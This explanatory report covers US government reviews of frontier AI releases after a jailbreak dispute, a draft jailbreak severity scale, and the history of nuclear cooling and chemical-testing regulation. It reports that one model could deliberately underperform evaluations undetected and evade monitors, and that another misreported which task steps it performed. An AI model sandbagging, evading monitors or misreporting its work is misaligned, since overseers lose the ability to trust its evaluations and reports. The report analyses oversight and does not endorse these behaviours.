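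Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. If 1% of attempts got through, and attempts were independent, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. But repeated attempts would give Anthropic's monitors more chances to notice, and Anthropic said that whatever got through might not be detailed enough to help an attacker. Anthropic gave no block rate for variations on the technique, which a determined attacker would probably try next.

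The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, roughly as Moussouris had predicted. Anthropic did not say how many more, so outsiders can't judge whether the tradeoff was worthwhile. In a later post, Moussouris argued that "trigger-happy guardrails" hold back defenders while attackers keep working.

When the new classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic's own tests had found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same flaws and write the same exploit. On that evidence, the classifier changed little about what a user could obtain. It did reduce the risk that the technique would give users access to more of Fable 5's abilities, which the published comparisons had not ruled out.

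According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic, which benefited from this judgement, is the only public source for it and gave no figures. If the account is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of safeguards that the Commerce Department had acted against. The two positions may be compatible, because even the best safeguards in the industry could leave more risk than the government would accept.

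Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users the next day. He cited his department's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He also wrote, in a letter seen by Reuters, that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government, DW reported. Anthropic publicly promised to give officials earlier access to future models and their safeguards, lend staff to government testers, supply computing power and report significant jailbreaks quickly. Much of this concerned later models and did not make Fable 5 safer, so it is hard to tell how much of the department's decision was due to the new classifier and how much to Anthropic's promises.

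In a social media post about the decision, quoted by GovConWire, Lutnick used the word "approve". The word has no legal force, and a department that grants export licences may use it out of habit. But it describes de facto licensing better than it describes a voluntary review, and a week later a White House official denied that the government gives such approval.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

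Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak was. In July, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, on which it was working with its Glasswing partners, Amazon among them. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four points:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- Breadth is the number of different targets or kinds of attack it works for.
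- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

The assessor adds up the scores to get a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors can raise the level if they think the sum understates the danger, for example because nobody can fix the problem soon, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0.

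This rule writes Anthropic's position in the baseline dispute into the scale. Judged by Anthropic's comparison tests, Amazon's finding would score zero for capability gain, so the ease of the technique would not count. An official worried about what else the technique might unlock would have to use the discretion to raise the level, or ask for more tests before anyone scored the finding.

The baseline also changes. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw before anyone else would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner can detect the flaw. That is reasonable when defenders know about a flaw, but less reassuring when the baseline changes because another company has released a more dangerous model. Uplift trials that compare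 a model only with its rivals have the same problem.

Adding the scores can also rank jailbreaks in the wrong order. Suppose each of the four scores ran from 0 to 4. A broad jailbreak that gave experts powerful new abilities but was secret and hard to use would score 4 + 4 + 0 + 0 = 8. A narrow one that gave attackers little benefit but was public and easy to use would score 1 + 1 + 4 + 4 = 10. An assessor could raise the first jailbreak's level but not lower the second's.

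Even with these faults, a shared scale would have helped in June. Amazon, Anthropic and the government could have scored each point separately, and the disagreement would probably have narrowed to capability gain and breadth, which someone could then have tested. But the draft does not name an independent scorer or link any level to a government decision.

### GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before it announced the model on 26 June. The release began with a limited preview for around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said it limited the release at the government's request and had told the government which companies were taking part. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, had described a larger role for the government to staff, saying it would be "approving access customer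 by customer", according to a report by The Information summarised in McNeal's *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (2026).

The White House offices for cyber policy and for science and technology had raised concerns about GPT-5.6, though officials did not point to a particular jailbreak. The administration reportedly wanted intelligence agencies to identify threats before hackers and foreign governments could use the model. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) noted that it was unclear how officials chose which customers were acceptable. During the Fable 5 dispute, an official had told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration, so that the government could strengthen its defences first.

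This reason for delay needs different evidence than the Fable 5 order did. A capability evaluation could show that GPT-5.6 was good enough at hacking to justify giving defenders a head start, even if its safeguards were excellent. To keep the delay from going on indefinitely, officials would also need some measure of when the defenders were ready, but they did not publish one.

A source told Axios on 7 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", and OpenAI announced that the delayed public launch would follow on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 8 July, reported that CAISI had done more testing and that OpenAI had sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. Nobody has said publicly which abilities CAISI tested, what it found or what result would have prolonged the preview. METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't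 provide this information, because it mostly concerned software work rather than hacking.

A White House official disputed this description. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios, adding that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". This is correct as a description of the executive order. But OpenAI accepted a staggered rollout, which it had said was not its preferred way to release models, two weeks after the government shut down its main competitor's product. In July, Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they didn't follow the order's voluntary path.

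### The two decisions compared

The same questions apply to both cases:

| | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Object of the tests | Whether users could get past the safeguards, and later how often a new classifier blocked one technique | CAISI's tests are undisclosed; OpenAI tested its safeguards |
| Baseline | Officials cited the level of Mythos; Anthropic compared the finding with eight other models | None stated |
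| Judge | Commerce Department, reportedly with the president's agreement | OpenAI formally; officials reportedly approved preview customers |
| What the judge needed to find | Unacceptable risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence | No published standard |
| Published evidence | Anthropic's tests and Moussouris's review, but no government assessment | OpenAI's own material, but no government results |
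| Appeal | Licence application or lawsuit | No formal decision to appeal against |

In practice, both companies carried the burden of proof, although the executive order does not place it on them. Anthropic had to satisfy the Commerce Department before it could restore its models, and OpenAI had to address officials' concerns before a wide launch. Neither company had a published standard to meet.

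OpenAI's case caused far less disruption because the negotiation took place before the public had the model, whereas Anthropic had to withdraw a product that it said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. But the negotiation is harder to challenge in court. The Fable 5 directive was a formal order, and a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn it, arguing in part that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers. A company left off the GPT-5.6 preview list had no comparable document to contest.

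Some critics of the Fable 5 order wanted the government to have more power over releases. Anthropic said officials should be able to block unsafe models through a fair, transparent process set out in law. Senator Mark Warner accepted that the government might sometimes need to restrict exports of frontier models, but told CyberScoop that such decisions needed clear rules and consistent standards. He also asked whether the administration's hostility towards Anthropic had driven the order. Officials could fairly answer that Congress had given them no such process and that they had only hours to respond to a warning from a credible company. This is a good defence of a short emergency order, but a weaker one of withholding the evidence from Anthropic, which needed it to fix the problem.

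Two cases are too few to answer Warner's question. OpenAI got gentler treatment, but it also had better relations with the administration, no publicly reported jailbreak and a model it hadn't yet released to the public. Any of these could explain the difference. The cases also don't show whether the restrictions prevented an attack, because nobody knows what would have happened without them. The two cases may also be unusual, since the press has little to report when a review ends without a dispute. Both concerned hacking, where testers can repeat a finding on other models within days, whereas a dispute over biological risk might depend on laboratory work that takes months.

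### Later models under the framework

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing on 3 September, went through the government's voluntary review after officials completed the framework. Altman said the review was not mandatory, "but we of course did it", according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*. He called the process productive. OpenAI had rated Astra its first model to reach "Critical" hacking ability under its own safety framework, meaning it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

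OpenAI slowed the release to add safety testing once it realised Astra might reach this level. It first gave the model to a restricted set of organisations, planned to open it to paying users within days, and limited the most powerful hacking capabilities to a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). This resembled the staged release of GPT-5.6, but OpenAI presented the added testing as its own decision.

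The published case for releasing Astra came entirely from OpenAI. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra resisted jailbreaks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, based on internal and external tests. It also disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor and, when testers pushed it to evade the monitors, could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, which should interest any agency that relies on a low score. The overview did not mention the government's review, so readers can't tell whether officials found anything, asked for changes or ran out of time.

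On 1 September, Anthropic divided its release as it had in June, making Fable 5.1 generally available and limiting Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the government had still not published its testing framework that month. Outsiders therefore could not check whether the government judged Astra and Anthropic's new models by the same standard.

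In late September, OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's own safety standards. It was less honest with users than its predecessor about which steps of a task it had carried out, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026). Executive Order 14409 covers only hacking ability, so a government review under the order could have passed the model without testing its honesty.

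## How nuclear regulators came to accept safety calculations

American regulators license nuclear reactors partly on computer calculations of an accident that nobody can test at full scale. In this accident, a large pipe breaks and the reactor loses its cooling water. The chain reaction stops, but radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing enough heat to melt it, so an emergency core cooling system has to flood the core with fresh water within a minute or so. Engineers calculate how hot the fuel would get, and the regulator decides whether to accept the calculations. The rules for that decision grew out of a dispute that began with a failed experiment in 1970.

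### Small tests and a hurried rule

In the 1960s, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) promoted and regulated nuclear power. It relied on the containment, the thick shell around a reactor, to hold back radioactivity if everything else failed. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes how experts reviewing two large new designs in 1966 realised that molten fuel might breach the containment. Safety then depended far more on keeping the fuel from melting, and therefore on the emergency cooling system.

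In November and December 1970, researchers in Idaho ran four small tests of an emergency cooling system. Walker (1992), in *Containing the Atom*, reports that they used an electrically heated core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. When they let the cooling water escape through a break and injected the emergency water, steam pressure blocked its path. About 90% of the emergency water flowed out through the break without reaching the core.

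The apparatus had one cooling loop, so water had fewer ways to reach the core than in a power reactor, which had two to four. The tests were therefore weak evidence that a real system would fail, but much stronger evidence against the computer programs, which had not predicted the result even for this simple apparatus. The AEC was relying on the same kind of program for full-sized reactors.

Experiments at Oak Ridge National Laboratory raised doubts about the cladding, the zirconium alloy tubes that hold the fuel. Hot cladding swells, which can block the flow of water, and becomes brittle, so it may shatter. Industry tests had indicated that swelling would stay below 60%, and manufacturers claimed that the cladding would hold at up to 2,700 °F. Oak Ridge found that swelling could exceed 100%, and found significant embrittlement after two minutes at 2,500 °F or 35 minutes at 1,950 °F. A temperature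 limit alone was therefore not enough to protect the cladding, because damage also depended on how long the heat lasted.

The AEC issued interim criteria in June 1971, before its task force had finished studying the problem. The criteria limited the calculated cladding temperature to 2,300 °F and required manufacturers to assume that emergency water injected in the first phase of the accident would be lost. Walker concludes that the AEC acted so quickly mainly for political reasons. More than fifty plant applications were under review, some regions were short of electricity, and Congress was about to hold hearings on licensing delays.

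### The hearings of 1972 and 1973

The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, attacked the interim criteria. In December 1971, the board considering a licence for the Indian Point 2 reactor near New York also expressed serious doubts about them. To avoid repeating the argument for every plant, the AEC held national hearings, starting in January 1972. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety* (2019), an account from the 1970s that sides with the critics, describes how they obtained internal AEC memos by threatening to sue under the Freedom of Information Act.

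The memos showed that some of the AEC's own experts disagreed with it. Before the AEC issued the criteria, Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, who ran the branch that assessed how reactor systems would perform, had written that the programs could not define performance well enough to provide a clear basis for licensing. Norman Lauben, a member of the AEC task force, testified that lowering one variable by 20% could change a calculation's result from acceptable cooling to a possible meltdown. Other witnesses said that 20% was within the measurement uncertainty. Stephen Hanauer, the task force's chairman, defended the criteria but admitted that Lauben understood this part of the problem better than he did.

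Lauben probably made the strongest technical objection, because it identified a specific weakness that others could check. The extent of the dissent is less clear. Philip Rittenhouse, an Oak Ridge metallurgist, read out the names of 28 colleagues who he said shared his reservations about the criteria. The list is good evidence that doubt was common among specialists, but it was not a survey, and people with reservations did not necessarily want to close reactors.

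The hearings also showed how the AEC's structure affected the evidence. Milton Shaw's division both developed new reactors and controlled research on the safety of existing ones. Curtis Haire, who managed safety research for the AEC's Idaho contractor, testified that his laboratory had been forced to cut from its reports nearly all discussion of what the failed tests meant for real reactors. Shaw replied that reports should contain facts and not speculation, a case of boundary-work, but regulators needed the information he called speculation. The AEC had moved Rosen to an advisory post shortly before the hearings, and the contractor later moved Haire to another job, though officials denied that this was a reprisal.

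The critics' main technical witness, the MIT physicist Henry Kendall, faced almost two weeks of cross-examination. He readily admitted that the laboratory experts knew more about emergency cooling than he did, but said he had the advantage of being able to speak freely. Alvin Weinberg, Oak Ridge's director, wrote to the AEC's chairman that he had "a basic distrust of very elaborate calculations of complex situations", especially without full-scale experiments to check them.

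Without waiting for the outcome, the AEC told local boards in autumn 1972 to disregard the cooling issue and proceed with licensing seventeen new plants. Kendall took this as proof that the AEC had already made up its mind.

### The settlement of 1974

By the end, most manufacturers wanted weaker criteria, but General Electric was willing to accept the existing ones. The critics argued that the AEC had no basis for licensing water-cooled reactors at all. The AEC's regulatory staff proposed slightly stricter criteria, and on 28 December 1973 the commissioners adopted most of the proposal as 10 CFR 50.46, which appeared in January 1974.

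It still applies, with amendments. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* sets five limits on the calculated course of the accident:

- The cladding must not get hotter than 2,200 °F.
- Oxidation must not consume more than 17% of the cladding's thickness at any point.
- The reaction between cladding and water must not produce more than 1% of the hydrogen that it would produce if all the cladding around the fuel reacted.
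- The core must keep a shape that water can cool.
- The system must keep removing heat for as long as the fuel needs it.

The oxidation limit partly addresses Oak Ridge's finding about time, because cladding oxidises more the longer it stays hot.

A company could meet limits on a calculated result by choosing favourable assumptions, so Appendix K to the regulation prescribed pessimistic ones. The company had to assume that the reactor had been running at 102% of its licensed power and that the heat from the fuel after shutdown was 20% above the standard estimate. For the most common type of reactor, it also had to assume that emergency cooling water was lost until the first rush of steam was over. The assumptions were chosen to overestimate the temperature, so that the AEC could license a plant without knowing the true figure.

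This made the calculations easier to review and compare. But the AEC had chosen the assumptions when it still knew little about some of the physics, so Kendall called the changes largely cosmetic. He was partly right. Appendix K accepted a heat-transfer formula, the Dougall-Rohsenow correlation, that later research found could overestimate cooling, so a calculation could contain an optimistic error even if it was pessimistic overall.

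The courts allowed the AEC to act on disputed evidence. Campaigners led by Ralph Nader had asked it to shut down twenty reactors or reduce their power because experts had criticised the interim criteria. The AEC refused, and the D.C. Circuit upheld its refusal in *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975). The law required "reasonable assurance" of safety, and the court reasoned that an agency could hardly investigate stricter standards if any adverse testimony forced it to close plants. Because the judges considered only whether the refusal was arbitrary or unlawful, and Nader's side had not taken part in the hearings on the criteria, the ruling did not establish that the AEC's calculations were right.

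### Realistic calculations and the LOFT experiments

The Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT), a small reactor in Idaho in which researchers could cause the accident on purpose, might have settled the dispute earlier, but it was years late. In 1970, the AEC expected the main tests to begin in late 1974. Walker attributes the delays to poor management by the contractor, a redesign, strict quality standards and tight budgets. The AEC was also putting more of its money into the breeder, a reactor that makes more fuel than it uses.

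In LOFT's first large-break test with nuclear fuel, in December 1978, the cladding stayed far below 2,200 °F, and water cooled it again sooner than in pessimistic calculations. Some specialists suspected that the temperature sensors attached to the outside of the rods had helped cool them. LOFT also produced only about 50 megawatts of heat, compared with roughly 3,000 in a large power reactor, so its temperatures could not be applied directly to larger reactors. It was most useful for checking the computer programs, because researchers could predict how a whole nuclear system would behave, run the accident and compare the results. Other experiments studied single processes or used electric heaters.

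By 1988, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had replaced the AEC as regulator, considered Appendix K much too pessimistic. In the Federal Register (1988), it gave companies a second option. They could calculate the accident realistically if they compared their model with experiments, estimated the uncertainty, and showed a high probability of staying within the limits. The NRC accepted a 95% probability as high enough.

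Suppose a realistic calculation gives a best estimate of 1,600 °F, and 95% of the possible results fall below 1,900 °F. The company compares the 1,900 °F figure, not the best estimate, with the 2,200 °F limit. If Appendix K gives 2,150 °F for the same plant, the realistic method leaves 300 °F of margin instead of 50 °F. The owner might then ask to run the reactor at higher power. Companies could keep using Appendix K, which did not require them to estimate the uncertainty.

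One commenter argued that the change was illegal because its only purpose was to save money. The NRC replied that safety factors exist to cover uncertainty and should shrink as knowledge improves. This is a good argument if the research covers the uncertainties that matter. The commenter also objected that full-scale data on emergency water bypassing the core were incomplete. The NRC answered that one full-scale test had already shown more margin than the small-scale tests had, and that companies would have to include the remaining uncertainty in their calculations.

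An anonymous industry insider claimed that experts were afraid to comment. The NRC dismissed this for lack of evidence. The commenter had given no details, but the claim was plausible after what happened to Rosen and Haire.

The NRC removed the faulty heat transfer formula from the list of acceptable ones but let companies keep it in models they already used, because comparisons with the NRC's own programs showed that those models were still very pessimistic overall. A company lost this permission if it changed its model in a way that lowered the calculated peak temperature by 50 °F or more. Without that condition, a company could have removed the pessimistic assumptions one by one while keeping the optimistic formula.

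Companies must also report errors, and they can't offset one against another. If one correction raises the calculated temperature by 40 °F and another lowers it by 30 °F, the NRC adds the absolute sizes and counts a change of 70 °F rather than 10 °F. A total over 50 °F counts as significant, and the company must report it within 30 days.

### Validating a model today

The NRC (2006) announced two matching guides, one advising companies on developing and validating accident models (Regulatory Guide 1.203) and one for its own reviewers. The developer first specifies the type of plant, the accident and the results that matter, such as peak cladding temperature. Validating a model for a large pipe break does not validate it for a slow leak, because different processes may control the temperature in a slow leak.

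Experts then list the physical processes involved and rank them by their influence on the result. In a large break, emergency water missing the core would rank high, while heat escaping through the reactor's outer wall would probably rank low in the first minute. The ranking determines where the developer needs the best data. It depends on the experts' judgement, and a process they overlook will not get the attention it needs.

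Next, the developer assembles a database of tests. Some isolate one process, such as water cooling a hot rod, and others reproduce a whole system, as LOFT did. Nearly all use equipment smaller than a power reactor, so the developer has to explain why the same physics would dominate at full size. Tests at several scales support that argument much better than many tests at one scale do.

The developer compares the model's predictions with experiments, first for single processes and then for whole systems. Whole-system comparisons matter because errors in two processes can cancel out in one experiment and add up in another. Agreement is weaker evidence if the developer adjusted the model using the same experiment. Where prediction and experiment disagree, the developer corrects the model or includes the error in the stated uncertainty.

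### The 59-run rule

Analysts commonly quantify the uncertainty by running the program 59 times. They first give each uncertain input, such as the leftover heat in the fuel, a range and a probability distribution. For each run, the computer draws a random value for each of these inputs and calculates a peak temperature. The analysts then compare the highest of the 59 temperatures with the limit.

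The requirement for 59 runs comes from a result that the statistician Samuel Wilks published in 1941. Let T be the temperature that 95% of all possible runs would stay below. Each run has a 0.95 chance of falling below T, so the probability that all 59 do is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 0.048. The probability that at least one run reaches T is therefore about 0.952. If the highest result is 1,950 °F, the analyst can say with 95% confidence that at least 95% of possible results are no higher than 1,950 °F. With 58 runs, the confidence is 94.9%, just short of the 95% target.

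The analyst needs 59 runs whether the model has five uncertain inputs or fifty, which is useful when each run takes a long time. Bounding temperature, oxidation and hydrogen together at the same confidence takes 124 runs in the usual version of the method.

The analyst has to report the maximum from the first set, because selective reporting would defeat the rule, as it would any test. An analyst who ran five sets and reported only the lowest maximum would have about a 22% chance of reporting a figure below T.

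The 95% also covers only the uncertainties the analyst includes in the model. If the program does not model steam blocking the emergency water, which happened in Idaho, the effect will be missing from all 59 runs. More runs would not help, so the rule's reliability depends on how well the program has been validated.

### Who calculates and who checks

The applicant does the calculation, and the NRC asks for the model, the accident scenarios, the comparisons with experiments, the uncertainty analysis, manuals on the program's theory and use, and the quality assurance programme, as well as the result. NRC staff review this material and can run their own programs. In 1988, the NRC wrote that twenty years of experience had shown that the most effective way to review a company's method was independent analysis with independent methods. Such analysis requires permanent staff as well as software,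 and a later NRC research plan set a goal of keeping people who could run, test and modify the NRC's programs.

Once the NRC has approved a method, companies can use it for other plants, and reviewers can focus on whether it suits the new case. This saves a lot of work, but a mistake in an approved method can affect many plants, which is a good reason for the strict rules on reporting errors.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside experts that Congress established in law in 1957, provides another check. Its reports on licence applications are public. According to an NRC record, it advised increasing the flow of emergency water for Indian Point 2. Before the 1988 rule, it also reviewed the NRC's method for estimating uncertainty. The committee and a second panel were generally favourable, but some reviewers doubted that anyone could demonstrate the method for the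 whole accident.

The committee can only advise, and its public advice is a much weaker check when the agency can keep the most inconvenient part private. It had urged more safety research for years before the Idaho tests, but the AEC largely ignored it. During the hearings, the AEC refused to let the committee testify and withheld its formal review of the interim criteria.

### A separate regulator and a first estimate of the risk

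Congress ended the AEC's double role with the Energy Reorganization Act, which President Ford signed on 11 October 1974. The AEC's successors, the NRC for regulation and the Energy Research and Development Administration, began work on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The split removed an obvious conflict of interest. It did not produce the cooling rule, which the AEC had already adopted, and the NRC still depended on companies for most of the calculations.

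The cooling rule assumes that the pipe breaks, without considering how likely that is. Earlier estimates of the chance of a serious accident had varied enormously. General Electric calculated that the chance of the emergency shutdown system failing when a reactor needed it was less than one in 400 trillion, while AEC staff put the system's failure rate at about one in a thousand. Hanauer called the company's estimate "nonsense". Very low estimates are also almost impossible to check. To show with 95% confidence that accidents happen less than once in a million reactor-years, regulators would need about three million reactor-years without one, which would take a fleet of 100 reactors about 30,000 years.

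The Reactor Safety Study, which the NRC published in 1975, tried to estimate the odds of a meltdown. Norman Rasmussen of MIT led the work for the AEC, whose leaders hoped it would reassure the public. His team traced how human errors and failures of valves, pumps and power supplies could combine to cause a meltdown, then calculated the odds from data on each. The 1974 draft put them at about one in 17,000 per reactor per year, much higher than the one in a million that many experts had assumed. Most of the risk came from small leaks, human error and faults that disabled several systems at once, rather than from the large pipe break that had dominated the hearings.

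The NRC asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In 1978 the group found the method sound and useful but said the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The group could not tell whether the estimated probabilities were too high or too low. It also criticised the executive summary, which compared the poorly known risk of reactors with well-measured risks such as air travel. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979. Two months later, a stuck valve and operators' mistakes led to a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The accident supported the study's finding that small failures mattered, though a single accident could not confirm the study's probability estimate.

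### Complaints of capture and delay

Hamblin (2023), in *Thomas R. Wellock. Safe Enough?*, describes the early AEC as "often bowing to industry preferences". The AEC's treatment of dissenters and its decision to license plants during the hearings support that view. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety* also notes that every reactor in operation or up for licensing could meet the interim criteria. Walker's evidence is more mixed, because some reactors could meet the criteria only by cutting power by an estimated 2% to 8%. Manufacturers also failed to get the final limits weakened. The AEC was probably too close to the industry but did not simply do what the industry wanted. Walker and Wellock both wrote as historians employed by the NRC, though Walker says the agency left him free to reach his own conclusions.

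Others blame regulation for holding back nuclear power. According to E&E News' *NRC historian details 'safe enough' reactor debate*, Wellock counted at least 120 cancelled plants and attributed the cancellations to public anxiety, higher construction costs and regulatory pressure. The count therefore doesn't show how many plants regulation alone stopped. A *Book Review* of Wellock's history is more favourable, finding that regulators made many mistakes but gradually improved, largely because they got better at quantifying risk.

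The NRC has been slowest at updating its own limits. After research found new ways for cladding to become brittle in this kind of accident, the NRC proposed revised criteria in *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems Cladding Acceptance Criteria* (2014). Its staff later drafted a final rule. In 2022 Ralph Meyer petitioned the NRC to amend the regulation, and the agency refused. The limits of 2,200 °F and 17% were still in force in July 2026. Large safety margins at existing plants can make this delay tolerable, but the 1988 rule lets owners use up some of that margin by raising power.

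## How chemical regulators came to accept company tests

Nuclear regulators can check a company's calculation by running their own program, but chemical regulators can rarely repeat a company's experiment because a cancer study may take two years and hundreds of rats or mice. Until the mid-1970s, authorities mostly accepted companies' safety reports without question, according to *Development in the 1970s*, a history from RQA, an association of research auditors. They became more careful after the largest private testing laboratory in the United States turned out to have invented some of its results.

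### The fraud at Industrial Bio-Test

Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), near Chicago, tested pesticides, drugs and household chemicals for their manufacturers. *"Ashamed" to Put His Name to It* (Rosner and Markowitz, 2023) reports that IBT carried out about 22,000 toxicology studies and did 35% to 40% of all the tests in private American laboratories.

Adrian Gross, a pathologist at the FDA, found the fraud in 1976 while spot-checking recent reports. He had started the checks after Senate hearings on falsified drug research. One of the reports was IBT's rat study of the arthritis drug Naprosyn. Schneider's *Faking It* reported that Gross became suspicious because none of the rats had developed cancer, although some ageing rats always do. At the laboratory, he compared the report with the raw data and found rats listed as dead in one place and alive in another.

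Philip Smith, who drafted the Naprosyn report, told a grand jury that nobody had done the final blood and urine tests. He left the tables for those results blank and refused to sign the report. The finished report he received had figures in those tables and his name on the signature page. IBT had also killed the rats 22 months into a 24-month study without telling the drug's maker.

IBT's study of TCC, a Monsanto antibacterial agent for soap, was worse. Staff kept the rats in a room they called the Swamp, where a faulty watering system soaked the cages, and replaced dead animals without reporting it. The laboratory's pathologist found testicular damage in treated rats. After long arguments with Monsanto, the final report said there was no damage at the lowest dose and claimed that decomposition had prevented part of the examination.

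In October 1983, after Schneider wrote, a federal court convicted three former IBT officials of mail fraud and false statements (EPA 1983). One of them, Paul Wright, had worked for Monsanto before and after his time at IBT. Rosner and Markowitz also found that a Monsanto manager had objected when a 1975 draft called one of the company's products "slightly tumorigenic", and that IBT changed the phrase to "does not appear to be carcinogenic". Both historians have been expert witnesses against Monsanto, but they base this account on the company's internal documents.

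The FDA audited 867 IBT studies and rejected 618, or 71%. In 1983, the EPA reported that only 16% of the IBT results it had reviewed were valid. Common Dreams' *"Poison Papers" Snapshot* (2017), an account hostile to the EPA, quotes an official who argued at a meeting against replacing all the studies because many had been done satisfactorily. At the same meeting, the EPA accepted that over 80% of the results were invalid.

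The EPA's reviewers checked whether the raw data supported each final report. A study could fail because its records were missing, so these percentages are not fraud rates. According to an EPA summary of the review, officials also did not examine studies that companies agreed to replace, and they presumed a study invalid if the company had chosen not to audit it, so a study could count as invalid without anyone having looked at the data.

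The EPA left most of the pesticides on sale while companies repeated the tests. It said it would consider cancelling a product if all its data were invalid, and might hold formal hearings if a review uncovered unreported harmful effects. In July 1983, it announced that it would take 34 pesticides off the market unless their makers supplied more safety data or committed to doing so. Canada banned six pesticides whose makers would not replace IBT's work. In Britain, a minister told Parliament that only one pesticide on the market had depended even partly on IBT's long-term studies (Hansard, 1984). A fraudulent study affected a decision much less when the regulator also had sound studies from other sources.

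### Good Laboratory Practice and shared data

RQA's *USA Population Safety at Risk* reports that an FDA survey found similar problems at other companies, so prosecuting IBT was not enough. The FDA's rules on Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) took effect in June 1979. The EPA issued its own rules for pesticide toxicology in 1983, and its *Good Laboratory Practice Standards* (1989) extended them to nearly all research supporting a pesticide application.

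Under Good Laboratory Practice (GLP), a laboratory writes a plan before a study starts, setting out the animals, doses, measurements and methods. It names a study director responsible for the whole study. Staff record each observation when they make it, and sign and date any correction without hiding the original entry. A quality assurance unit, whose members do not work on the study, inspects the work in progress and compares the final report with the raw data. The laboratory then archives the data and samples so that a government inspector can reconstruct the study years later.

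These rules would have made the Naprosyn fraud much harder. Whoever filled in Smith's blank tables would also have had to forge the laboratory records behind them and get the figures past the quality assurance unit. But that unit works for the laboratory, which still depends on its clients. In 1991, more than a decade after the first GLP rules, the EPA began investigating Craven Laboratories in Texas for falsifying pesticide data.

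The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, extended GLP to other countries. In 1981 it published its own GLP principles and a set of Test Guidelines, which are standard instructions for particular safety tests. Its decision on the Mutual Acceptance of Data that year required member countries to accept each other's studies if the laboratory had followed a Test Guideline and GLP. Thirty-one members and five other countries were taking part by 2012, according to *Pesticide Safety* (2014), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO.

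A company can therefore use one rat study in dozens of countries, which saves money and reduces animal testing. Governments have to accept the data but can draw their own conclusions, so one country may ban a chemical that another approves based on the same study. Each country also depends on the others' inspectors, so participating governments evaluate one another's inspection programmes.

### Validating a new test

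An inspector can confirm that a laboratory followed a Test Guideline, but not that the test predicts harm. OECD's *Guidance Document on the Validation and International Acceptance of New or Updated Test Methods* (2005), usually called Guidance Document 34, covers how to validate the test itself. A valid test must be reliable, meaning that it gives reproducible results within and between laboratories over time. It must also be relevant, meaning that it measures or predicts the effect that matters for a stated purpose.

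One example is the direct peptide reactivity assay, which tests for chemicals that cause skin allergies. Many of these chemicals bind to proteins in the skin, so chemists mix the test chemical with two short protein fragments, wait about 24 hours and measure how much of each fragment has disappeared. In the standard version, an average loss above 6.38% counts as positive.

A test's developer must first explain its regulatory purpose and how the measurement relates to the harm. In a trial run called prevalidation, the developer then refines the instructions and at least one other laboratory tries them. Tests that work well for their inventors sometimes do worse elsewhere, perhaps because the instructions leave out something the inventors do without thinking.

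The main study usually needs three or four laboratories. They receive coded samples so that staff don't know which chemicals are harmful, and the organisers decide beforehand how much disagreement they will accept. For the allergy test, the OECD's Test Guideline 442C reports roughly 85% agreement between repeated runs in one laboratory and 80% between laboratories.

The organisers also have to compare the test's predictions with known results. Sensitivity is the share of harmful chemicals that a test flags, and specificity is the share of harmless ones that it clears. The allergy test flagged 88 of the 109 chemicals that had caused allergic reactions in a standard mouse test, a sensitivity of 81%. It cleared 37 of the 48 that had not, a specificity of 77%.

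But the mouse test is imperfect. An American government review in 1999 found that it agreed with human evidence for about 72% of chemicals, so the new test may sometimes give a different result from the mouse test and be correct for people. Good human data are scarce, especially for harmless chemicals, because doctors investigate rashes but seldom record when a chemical causes none. Animal results are therefore often the best reference available.

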